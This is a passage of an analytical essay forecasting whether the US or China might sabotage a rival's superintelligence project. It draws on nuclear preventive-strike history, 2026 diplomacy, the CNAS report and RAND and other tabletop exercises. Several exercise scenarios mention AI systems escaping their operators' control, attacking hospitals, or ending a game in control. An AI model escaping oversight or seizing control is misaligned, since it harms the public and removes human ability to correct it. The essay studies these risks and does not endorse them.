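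AI is also part of the ordinary economy, so attacking it could harm businesses in many countries, including the attacker's own, which raises *c*. The nuclear record gives little reason to think civilian status alone protects a facility. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and the Bushehr plant, which Iraq bombed repeatedly in the 1980s, was meant to generate electricity. Fuhrmann thinks the number of sites matters more. Iraq in 1981 and Syria each had one facility whose loss would stall the programme, whereas Iran had several. A large AI company with many data centres is more like Iran.

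AGI and nuclear weapons also differ in their thresholds. A power shift is most likely to provoke an attack when it crosses an obvious military line, and the first nuclear test is the clearest example. CNAS warns that AGI may have no distinct, observable starting point. It adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or weapons, and might fail. Kreps notes in her chapter that anyone can copy or hide code, whereas inspectors can count missiles.

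However, the nuclear threshold was less clear at the time than it looks in retrospect. American officials did not know in 1994 whether North Korea already had enough plutonium for a bomb, and Iran spent years close to a weapon without building one. Unclear thresholds delayed some decisions and hurried others. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of nuclear proliferation, similarly argues that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they can't judge.

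The most serious difference between these cases and superintelligence may be the pace. Israel and Iran first discussed attacking Iraq's nuclear sites in 1977, four years before Israel bombed Osirak. American officials debated China's programme for well over a year. That left time to consult allies, approach Moscow and let the alarmists and the sceptics argue. In an intelligence explosion a government might have only a few months, with less chance of a late diplomatic opening like Carter's trip to Pyongyang. Speed could also lead to inaction, because a government that has never planned such an attack may be unable to prepare one in time.

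Finally, the stakes might be larger with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons. A government that let a rival get the bomb could still protect itself with its own nuclear weapons or an ally's, as the United States did after the Soviet test in 1949 and the Chinese test in 1964. Leaders who believed, contrary to Fearon, that superintelligence would make nuclear weapons useless would not expect to have the protection that made restraint tolerable.

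### Why the cases do not give a base rate

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. Here the base rate depends mostly on which cases count as similar.

Four of the seven cases in the table ended in an attack, or 57%. Adding the invasion of Iraq makes it five out of eight, or 63%. Restricting the list to targets that could have inflicted enormous losses, and adding the Soviet Union and China in 1969, makes it none out of four. Counting years gives yet another answer. If there had been ten hostile pairs of states, each with a nuclear programme to worry about for twenty years, five attacks would be a rate of 2.5% per pair per year. (The numbers of pairs and years are invented, but any real count would involve similar choices.)

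None of the four cases that most closely match the United States and China today ended in an attack, but four cases are weak evidence that an attack is unlikely. If the chance of an attack were 30% each time, all four would still end without one about a quarter of the time. At 50%, that would happen about once in sixteen.

The seven cases are also not independent, so they may provide only as much evidence as three or four separate ones would. Israel or the United States carried out every attack in the table, and the targets were three neighbouring countries. Israel's experience at Osirak must have influenced its decision about Syria, and the 2025 strikes on Iran led fairly directly to those of 2026.

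Secrecy also distorts the list. The American debate about China became public only when the files were declassified, and other governments may have considered attacks and decided against them without historians finding out, which would make attacks look more common than they were. Successful covert sabotage could make them look less common, because the victim may have blamed an accident.

Earlier history doesn't help much. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* compares four theories on twelve shifts of power among the great powers between 1860 and 1945. It finds that war was likely when the declining state had a strategy of manoeuvre, aimed at a quick victory, and that the shift passed peacefully when that state expected a war of attrition. This fits the threshold model, in which leaders attack when they think they can succeed without heavy losses. But with only twelve cases, coding one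 or two differently could change which theory looks best, and none of those states had nuclear weapons.

The historical record is more useful for checking a forecast than for producing one. If the threshold model gives a 40% chance that a nuclear-armed state will openly attack another's AI project, the forecaster should be able to explain why the attacker's leaders would act when Eisenhower and Johnson did not. One good enough reason might be that they believe superintelligence would make nuclear deterrence ineffective. They would probably need a stronger reason than expecting the rival to become much richer and somewhat stronger, because American leaders expected something similar of the Soviet Union and accepted it.

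## What governments have said and done about advanced AI so far

A state that does not expect superintelligence will not attack a rival to prevent it, however easy the attack would be, because its leaders put *p*, the chance of being dominated, close to zero. So a forecaster needs to know how worried leaders are before asking what their saboteurs can do. A fair amount of public evidence shows how worried they are, and the best of it is actions that required a government to give something up.

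### Mixed signals from Washington

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project was a secret programme under army control. Nearly two years after the recommendation, Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

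President Trump describes advanced AI as a race. In July he told reporters that whoever wins it "is probably going to win, period", according to Thomas Greminger's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). His statements on the dangers of AI shifted during the autumn. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and opposed any "globalist regulation",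 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, and the White House said in September that China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A count of official mentions of superintelligence would therefore show a surge in the autumn of 2026, but because the surge came from a change of name, it wouldn't show that officials had started to expect machines far more capable than people.

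Chip exports are a better test of what governments believe because they involve money. Trump has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. Analysts in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) warn that the sales threaten a key American advantage. Rendall and colleagues infer that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A government that feared subjugation by a Chinese superintelligence would probably not sell China the chips to build one.

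A government that feels safely ahead can take superintelligence seriously and still sell chips, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. But the restrictions followed a scandal over alleged Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, which Beijing calls a smear, so they may reflect the scandal more than anyone's view of AGI. Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips anyway, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

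The clearest sign of alarm is a reported request from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. In early December The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

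The NSA request suggests that officials who are unmoved by talk of superintelligence can react quickly to a discovery that affects their own work. It also shows a limit on state control, since the companies agreed to only part of what the agency asked for. Both points matter for forecasting what Washington would do if a laboratory reported an intelligence explosion.

### What China's leaders want

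The Chinese government's aims matter more for a forecast of sabotage, because China is more likely to be the trailing state. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. He said they want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and cited a 2017 national plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative as evidence. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about reaching AGI.

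Planned spending fits Chan's description. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of about $160 billion each, roughly nine times Alibaba's annual rate. Chan says the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the contest were only about computing power and AGI.

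He gives two reasons for China's different approach. Officials expect more from AI in factories and robots than from a race to the most capable model, and the country is short of advanced chips and capital. A forecast depends on which reason matters more. A larger supply of chips might lead China to pursue AGI if shortages are holding it back, but not if its leaders do not think AGI is worth pursuing.

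China's supply of domestic AI chips is growing. Chan describes the country's drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors as its own "Manhattan Project-like program". Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chinese manufacturers aim to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, to 100,000 within one or two years. This programme would be useful to China whether it wanted AGI or only better factories, so we can't infer its goal from the programme.

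In *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of Chinese policy to judge how far China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that the truth is probably a messy, still-developing mix of all four. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. An essay in American Affairs similarly contrasts the American idea of a sprint to AGI with the way senior Chinese figures discuss the technology.

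Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But a secret Chinese programme would be hard to detect from outside until it was large enough to need unusual amounts of power or chips. Anthropic's disclosures about how little computing power it uses for training suggest that such a programme might not need to be very large.

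Chan and Stokes disagree less than they seem to. Chan spoke in April about policymakers' aims, while Stokes wrote in August about a whole country whose priorities were shifting. On either account, Beijing is not acting as if it expects a rival to gain permanent domination in the next year or two.

### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China have discussed AI at a high level since 2024, with a long gap in the middle.

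| Date | Place | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | First talks between the two governments on AI, covering its risks and how to manage them |
| November 2024 | Lima | Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi discuss AI and tell their representatives to set up a channel for further talks |
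| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agree on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agree, according to Bessent, that humans must take part in major military decisions |

The United States and China had not held a second round of official AI talks by November 2025, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025). At the time, Chinese security scholar Zhang Tuosheng was urging both governments to resume the talks and put military AI on the agenda. Within a year, Trump and Xi had discussed AI at three meetings.

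The September agreement was the most specific. The two leaders agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent later said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

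Much is missing from these agreements. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks includes the agreement on military decisions. Bessent described it on television but did not define a "major" military action. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The two governments may have different ideas of what they agreed.

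The channel also covers only some of the dangers. Beijing could use it to warn Washington if a Chinese model escaped its developers' control and attacked American hospitals. But if an American company's AI began to improve itself very quickly, that would not be an incident of this kind, and Washington would have little reason to report it to the country most likely to be frightened by it. The talks do not appear to involve inspections, and the leading state has made no promise about what it would do with a large lead. The talks are evidence that both governments worry about accidents, but neither seems yet to be bargaining over domination.

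Competition continued throughout. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Espionage and sabotage remain possible despite the summit. The next meeting is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The CNAS report and the reply from Beijing

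On 27 August, a month before Xi's visit to Washington, CNAS published Stokes's report. Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama White House, did not predict when AGI would arrive. He assumed a world in which it was imminent or already existed, and reasoned from there about what the two countries might do. He divided the future into four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
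2. One country is on the cusp of AGI.
3. One country has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both countries have it.

He warned that the phases could blur together because AGI may have no observable starting point. A government might then think it was in the second phase, with time left for prevention, when its rival had already reached the third.

In the second and third phases, the country that is behind has a reason to interfere. Stokes considers diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and physical attack. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he calls missile and bomb attacks "the most dangerous" option. The United States would be in this position only if China made a surprise breakthrough, since American companies are currently ahead.

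CNAS makes nine recommendations to American policymakers, including opening diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, tracking the inputs and performance of frontier AI, and cushioning AGI's effects on society. It also recommends that officials simulate a crisis to learn when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI, and that the US prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS does not recommend an attack, but Stokes wants agencies to take the option seriously. At a CNAS event on 3 September, he suggested that the Pentagon and the NSA start working out what intelligence they would need to justify one.

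Press coverage simplified the report. Wilkins (2026), in Futurism's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described it as a call to begin preparing drills, which is fairly close to the text. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, turned an option into an instruction. The article also said that the United States should "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", but the quoted words probably come from a general account of what any country that is behind could do, since they refer to "the leading state" and not to China.

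The AI-written summary of *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, turned the report's discussion of strikes into a proposal and a "recommendation". The Chinese news site Guancha ran a similar headline, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), roughly "'Reckless in the extreme': American think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centres". None of these headlines included Stokes's most direct recommendation of hostile action, which was to prepare to steal Chinese technology.

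The state-run Global Times then published an angry reply. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that people moving between think tanks and government could carry extreme ideas with them. It gave the example of Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS who later coordinated Asia policy in the White House. It also said that the United States and China are both nuclear powers and that China "will not let this fantasy succeed".

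Global Times also quoted Stokes as saying the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and treated this as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy all along. He was actually comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which earlier policymakers had to learn about before they could decide what to do.

The Chinese complaint still has some basis. Militaries get better at operations they rehearse, and Stokes assumes that the United States might use force to stop research in another country's data centres. A quiet exercise to find out whether intervention made sense could look to Beijing like preparation to intervene.

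This episode is weak evidence about what either government would do. Global Times did not say how China would respond to an attack, name a red line, or discuss whether AGI might be near, and it treated the American plan as a Cold War fantasy. Xi went ahead with his state visit three weeks later. The episode does show that Chinese state media judge American intentions partly by what people outside government recommend, relying on reports that exaggerate those recommendations. If Chinese officials do the same in a crisis, they could come to think an attack is more likely even if the US government has decided nothing.

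### Who decides for "the state"

The parts of a government can diverge widely, as events in 2026 showed. No government is the single decision-maker in the threshold model, where the trailing state weighs costs and benefits and then acts. In the United States, a congressional commission wanted a race, the president permitted chip sales and later let officials restrict them, and Bessent had to play down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports.

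Companies are another centre of power. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper that proposed MAIM, is now Meta's chief AI officer, and on 22 November he published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. His employer, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August that actions that "slow geopolitical rivals" were important. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and compare this with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Leaders may therefore base their estimates of *p* partly on information from people who gain if those estimates are high.

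China is also divided on AI. Its policymakers emphasise adoption, while DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Outsiders can see much less of the arguments among these groups.

These divisions affect a forecast most when time is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a president who has received an alarming report will want to attack the rival's project. In the normal process, the defence chiefs and main allies can object, and each would talk the president out of it half the time. The chance of an attack is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. If the president decides in a day with two or three aides, it is 30%. If the process is equally likely to be followed or bypassed, the overall chance is about 19%, and most of that comes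 from the case in which it is bypassed.

Haste can also prevent an attack, because a cautious president who decides quickly and alone may ignore hawkish advisers who would have prevailed over several weeks of meetings. Either way, the forecast depends on who takes part in the decision, which can change with an election or a dismissal.

Treating a state as a single actor can still be useful. When leaders believe that national survival is at stake, a few people at the top tend to make the decisions, and the result may look more like one actor's choice than ordinary chip policy does. Interests such as avoiding nuclear war also outlast particular leaders. But a forecast for "China" or "the United States" averages over several possible groups of decision-makers, and its range should be wide enough to cover them.

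### Disbelief and how it might end

Rendall and colleagues expect officials to dismiss superintelligence for lack of evidence and experience. If officials do, governments may underestimate the danger that an AI system will escape control, but they are also less likely to start a preventive war, because a leader who attacked a nuclear power would have to believe something that most colleagues regard as science fiction.

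Much of the public record suggests that the US and Chinese governments are not very alarmed about superintelligence. Trump dismissed the most extreme fears about AI in September, Chinese officials focus on factories and robots, and the agreements between the two countries cover accidents and human control of weapons. The name "super intelligence" may also make the idea seem more familiar and therefore less alarming.

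Hendrycks and Khoja think the disbelief would not last. They argue that once states saw that a rival was about to build superintelligence, governments could easily justify sabotage to their own citizens and to other countries as self-preservation. What counts as acceptable strategy can change quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States took steps that few people would have predicted from its conduct that summer. A year later it had adopted a national security strategy that endorsed striking first against emerging threats, and about six months after that it invaded Iraq.

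Rendall and colleagues partly agree. They think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it were evident that a rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. So the two sides differ mainly about how evident it would be. OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 went unnoticed outside the company for nine months, which suggests that governments could stay complacent well into an explosion. They might then learn about it all at once, from a spy, a leak or a new model with startling abilities, and have little time left to decide what to do.

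Governments could also alarm each other through rhetoric, without any such discovery. Rendall and colleagues fear that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to do so if the American claim that there is a race becomes widely accepted. American officials could then cite China's response as proof that they had been right. Disputes over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would add to the tension.

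### What calm conduct is worth as evidence

A forecaster can roughly estimate how much the present calm should change her mind. Suppose she starts with a 30% probability that China would sabotage an American project after an alarming discovery, and a 70% probability that it would hold back. No such discovery has happened yet, so China would probably behave calmly now in either case, say with 80% probability if it would later sabotage and 95% if it would hold back. After observing calm conduct, she should lower her estimate of sabotage from 30% to about 27%.

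She should learn so little because several explanations fit what China is doing:

- Its leaders do not expect superintelligence, so they see nothing to prevent.
- They expect it but think they can copy American advances soon enough. Chan describes large-scale campaigns to train Chinese models on the outputs of American ones.
- They fear it but doubt that sabotage would work.
- They are preparing in secret.

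All four kinds of leader are consistent with summits, chip factories and angry editorials, but they would behave very differently after a discovery. The first might change course completely once convinced, while the third would change only if someone showed that an attack was feasible. The restraint of earlier leaders who faced a rival's bomb is of limited help in predicting this, since most of them already believed in the threat.

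American conduct is also limited as evidence because the United States has been ahead throughout, so its record shows only how it behaves as the leading state. Stokes wanted an exercise to explore whether it would tolerate a Chinese lead, and nothing Washington has done since 2024 settles that question.

Some actions would be more informative because a worried state is much more likely to take them than a calm one. They include building a large intelligence effort directed at a rival's laboratories, moving frontier computing to protected sites, or telling the rival privately which step would bring a response. Stokes notes that for decades the American government has not organised itself to steal technological secrets, so doing so now would be a notable change. If a worried state had a 60% chance of taking such a step and a calm one a 20% chance, seeing it would raise a forecaster's estimate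 that the state is worried from 30% to 56%.

Governments would try to hide most of these preparations, and some responses need little preparation. In the earlier example, leaders who put *p* at 0.05 would reject a covert operation with a one-in-five chance of success. If one intelligence briefing raised *p* to 0.6, they would approve the same operation that week.

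## What exercises with officials and experts have shown

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so researchers use tabletop exercises, which are structured role-plays in which people act as decision-makers in an invented crisis. By October 2025, RAND and the team behind the game Intelligence Rising had together run 95 such exercises on advanced AI, and several other groups have run their own.

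### How an exercise runs

Organisers write a crisis scenario, give each player a role, such as president or head of an AI company, and brief everyone on what has happened. In each round, called a turn, the players argue, settle on actions and then hear what happened next. After the last turn, they hold a debrief to explain their choices and what they would change.

Exercises differ in how the outcome of each turn is decided. In the simplest, the organisers write every turn beforehand, so the players' choices don't change the story. In others, a referee decides on the spot. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe two ways to make those rulings less arbitrary. The referee can use a matrix that compares the resources behind each action, or the organisers can appoint a "white cell", people who take part only to judge.

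In its Day After AGI exercises, RAND writes the events of each turn beforehand. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to sixteen players spend two hours as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they ask questions, discuss options and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it and make recommendations again. Then they look back at their first recommendations. Players represent their department's interests but do not have to imitate anyone who has held the post. Notetakers record the discussion,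 and analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the series of exercises. He describes its aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The analysts mostly want to learn what information, tools and plans officials would lack in a crisis. Forecasters can therefore learn a good deal from the series about what officials argue over, but much less about how often they would choose each option.

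### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario closest to an AGI race. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

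The players had to judge whether either claim was believable, and many wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They often favoured more investment, looser energy regulation, and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Their other recommendations differed depending on three judgements.

- Some thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. They took more seriously the options that would help American developers but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.
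- Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI itself wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.
- Players disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

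Everyone had heard the same briefing, so these differences came from the players. In the terms of the threshold model, they disagreed about the chance of being dominated (*p*) and the harm it would do (*L*). A forecaster who had the president's intelligence reports would still need to know who was taking part in the decision.

The size of the invented programme may also have affected how players reacted. Four American companies together plan to spend more than three times its $200 billion in 2026, so that sum would not by itself put China ahead. Players who compared the two figures may have been calmer than players who only heard that China had a moonshot.

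### Cyber Surprise

The clearest calls for sabotage came in Cyber Surprise, an exercise that RAND ran six times in 2025 and that is described in detail in *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that can find and repair software flaws by itself. American spies then begin to lose long-standing access to Chinese networks because China is fixing the weaknesses they relied on. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but does not rule out a third party, or an AI system that its operators no longer control.

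Many players argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting the remaining access before it ended. Others suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it" and thought a lasting shift in power could justify risking retaliation. The players had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do or how advanced comparable American models were.

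This is the best available evidence that a shrinking opportunity to act pushes people towards sabotage. LING MAO was defending Chinese networks by repairing them, and American players took the repairs as a reason to attack. But the scenario rewarded haste, because the Americans lost more access each day they waited. If their access had been stable, the same players might have asked for better intelligence first. The account also omits the share of players who favoured sabotage and the odds of success they had in mind.

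The players also did not agree on how to interfere. Stealing the model would give the United States a copy but leave China's system running, while sabotage would slow China without directly helping American developers. A government with only one way into the Chinese network might have to choose between the two.

### What other RAND scenarios add

In Robot Insurgency, players faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. If China had launched it, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They could not do both, so blaming the wrong source could have made an enemy of a partner they needed. In all four runs, players wanted a back channel to Beijing already in place for such an emergency. The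 channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 might serve this purpose.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The players' response depended partly on whether they thought AI had made biological threats somewhat worse or changed them completely. They also had to judge what would deter other states from acquiring biological weapons and what would provoke them.

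RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which the American government has to defend AI projects. China exploits Americans' anger about AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence and sabotage quickly enough to respond. If a real government were as slow, an attacker would face fewer consequences for covert attacks on its data centres and would be more willing to try them.

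### Games with rival teams

All the participants in these RAND exercises were on the same side, and the organisers decided China's actions in advance. In other games, players also control the rival. Intelligence Rising has four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and a facilitator then resolves all the actions at once. Each team may take only two policy actions a turn, some of them in secret, and must also divide its AI research among competing goals. The facilitator decides which actions succeed based partly on each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

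Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. All of them predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, but the study still gives an unusually candid account of what happened and how far to trust its findings.

Teams raced in most games, and theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Blocs usually formed along national lines. In the resulting races, the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Disrupting the chip supply slowed progress but did not stop it, and made the world less stable. Agreements were hard to reach and enforce, and players often deceived each other about them. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so there was not always a single winner to attack.

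The facilitators became much more worried about war as they ran more games. They also came to think that the best outcomes usually required governments with opposing ideologies to guarantee each other's autonomy. That fits the bargaining argument about closing windows.

The study also lists reasons for caution. The three facilitators designed and ran the game and helped write the study. They swapped lessons between games, so their recollections are not independent, and they had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. A game that ended in war would probably do that better than one that ended in a quiet understanding.

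A fixed end time may also encourage attacks, because players know they will not face retaliation after the session ends. Real leaders expect to go on governing after a crisis. This difference could partly explain the facilitators' finding that losing players turn to force in the endgame.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, runs games in which someone also plays the AI systems. One participant has described two of them. In one, an American government that was unusually competent and alarmed about AI led an international pause, and humans kept control fairly easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the competent and alarmed one, and it also regarded American dominance as unacceptable. It had little to offer an American side that did not share its fears, and it could not win over even economic partners such as Brazil. That game ended with the AI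 systems in control.

The two games suggest that a pause depends heavily on whether the leading state wants one. But they also differed in other ways, including the goals that the AI player drew at random, and each was played only once, so these effects can't be separated. The game with the alarmed Chinese government began about nine months before superintelligence, which left Beijing little time. One person involved thought the Chinese team could have bargained harder and earlier. At one point conventional missiles destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made each month of chip production in Taiwan larger relative to what remained.

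RAND has also built games about relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one in which players act as national leaders who are bringing AGI into their economies and armed forces. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, which is directly about preventive attack. The game is designed to study when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect the risks they will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the results of early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. These are the right questions for a forecaster, but the results will depend on how the game models the success of an attack.

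### Who decides whether sabotage works

A game about sabotage needs a value for *s*, the chance that sabotage succeeds, and without a good public estimate the referee has to choose one. The players' later decisions then partly reflect the referee's assumption about the largest unknown in the forecast.

In the threshold model's example, with the chance of domination at 60%, a missile strike was worth launching if its chance of success was above 40%. Suppose two referees run the same scenario with equally capable players, but one believes that strikes on data centres succeed 60% of the time and the other believes they succeed 20% of the time. Attacks would often succeed in the first referee's games, so players would order more of them, and the referee would report that states attack each other over AI. The second referee would report that deterrence holds, because players would learn to stop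 attacking after most of their strikes failed.

Referees also set the consequences of an attack. In an exercise described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players were then responding to the moderator's opinion about Beijing, which may have been correct. A player of Intelligence Rising recalled planning only anonymous cyberattacks until a facilitator mentioned in private that other countries would condone military force, and the game ended up including an invasion of the United States.

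Day After exercises avoid such rulings because the second turn does not depend on the first. Players still don't know whether an action would succeed, so each makes a private guess. Suppose two players both recommend sabotaging LING MAO. One thinks success is nearly certain and would drop the idea if an adviser put the odds at one in five. The other would try at any odds. The notes record two votes for sabotage, although the players would disagree if a real intelligence service gave the lower estimate.

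### Players and stakes

Most people who play Chinese leaders in the published exercises have never worked for the Chinese government. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight entirely online. None took place in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. Playing a member of the Politburo must be harder. A forecast of sabotage depends most on the choices China would make if it were behind, which these players are least equipped to imitate.

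Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the Day After method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Fifteen to twenty officials in each country played their own cabinet, a role they know. However, the crisis they faced was criminal misuse of a government-backed AI model, not a rival state's AI project. The same exercise with former Chinese officials would be much more informative about Beijing, if organisers could find any willing to take part and speak freely.

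The mix of players varies a lot even within one scenario. Robot Insurgency had 50 players over four runs, including 17 current or former American officials. The third run had one current or former official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior, while all eleven players in the fourth run had government experience. One session of each kind is too few to show whether officials behave differently from analysts.

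People who choose to play also tend to be interested in AI already. RAND invited officials partly because they had shown an interest in it, and Intelligence Rising found most of its players through word of mouth among people concerned about AI strategy and risk. Five of its games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on those risks. People like this probably find an intelligence explosion more believable than a typical finance minister does. They would act sooner in a game than a real cabinet, which might spend the first week arguing about whether the threat exists.

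The stakes in an exercise are low, and it is hard to tell which way that biases the results. Players can order a missile strike without fearing for anyone's life, which makes it easier to choose force. But they also know that colleagues are watching and that analysts will write up the session, so they may be more careful than a frightened president with two aides would be in a real crisis.

Nobody can yet check these exercises against real outcomes, because no state has responded to an imminent superintelligence. They could be misleading in the same direction every time without anybody noticing.

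### Varying the chance of success

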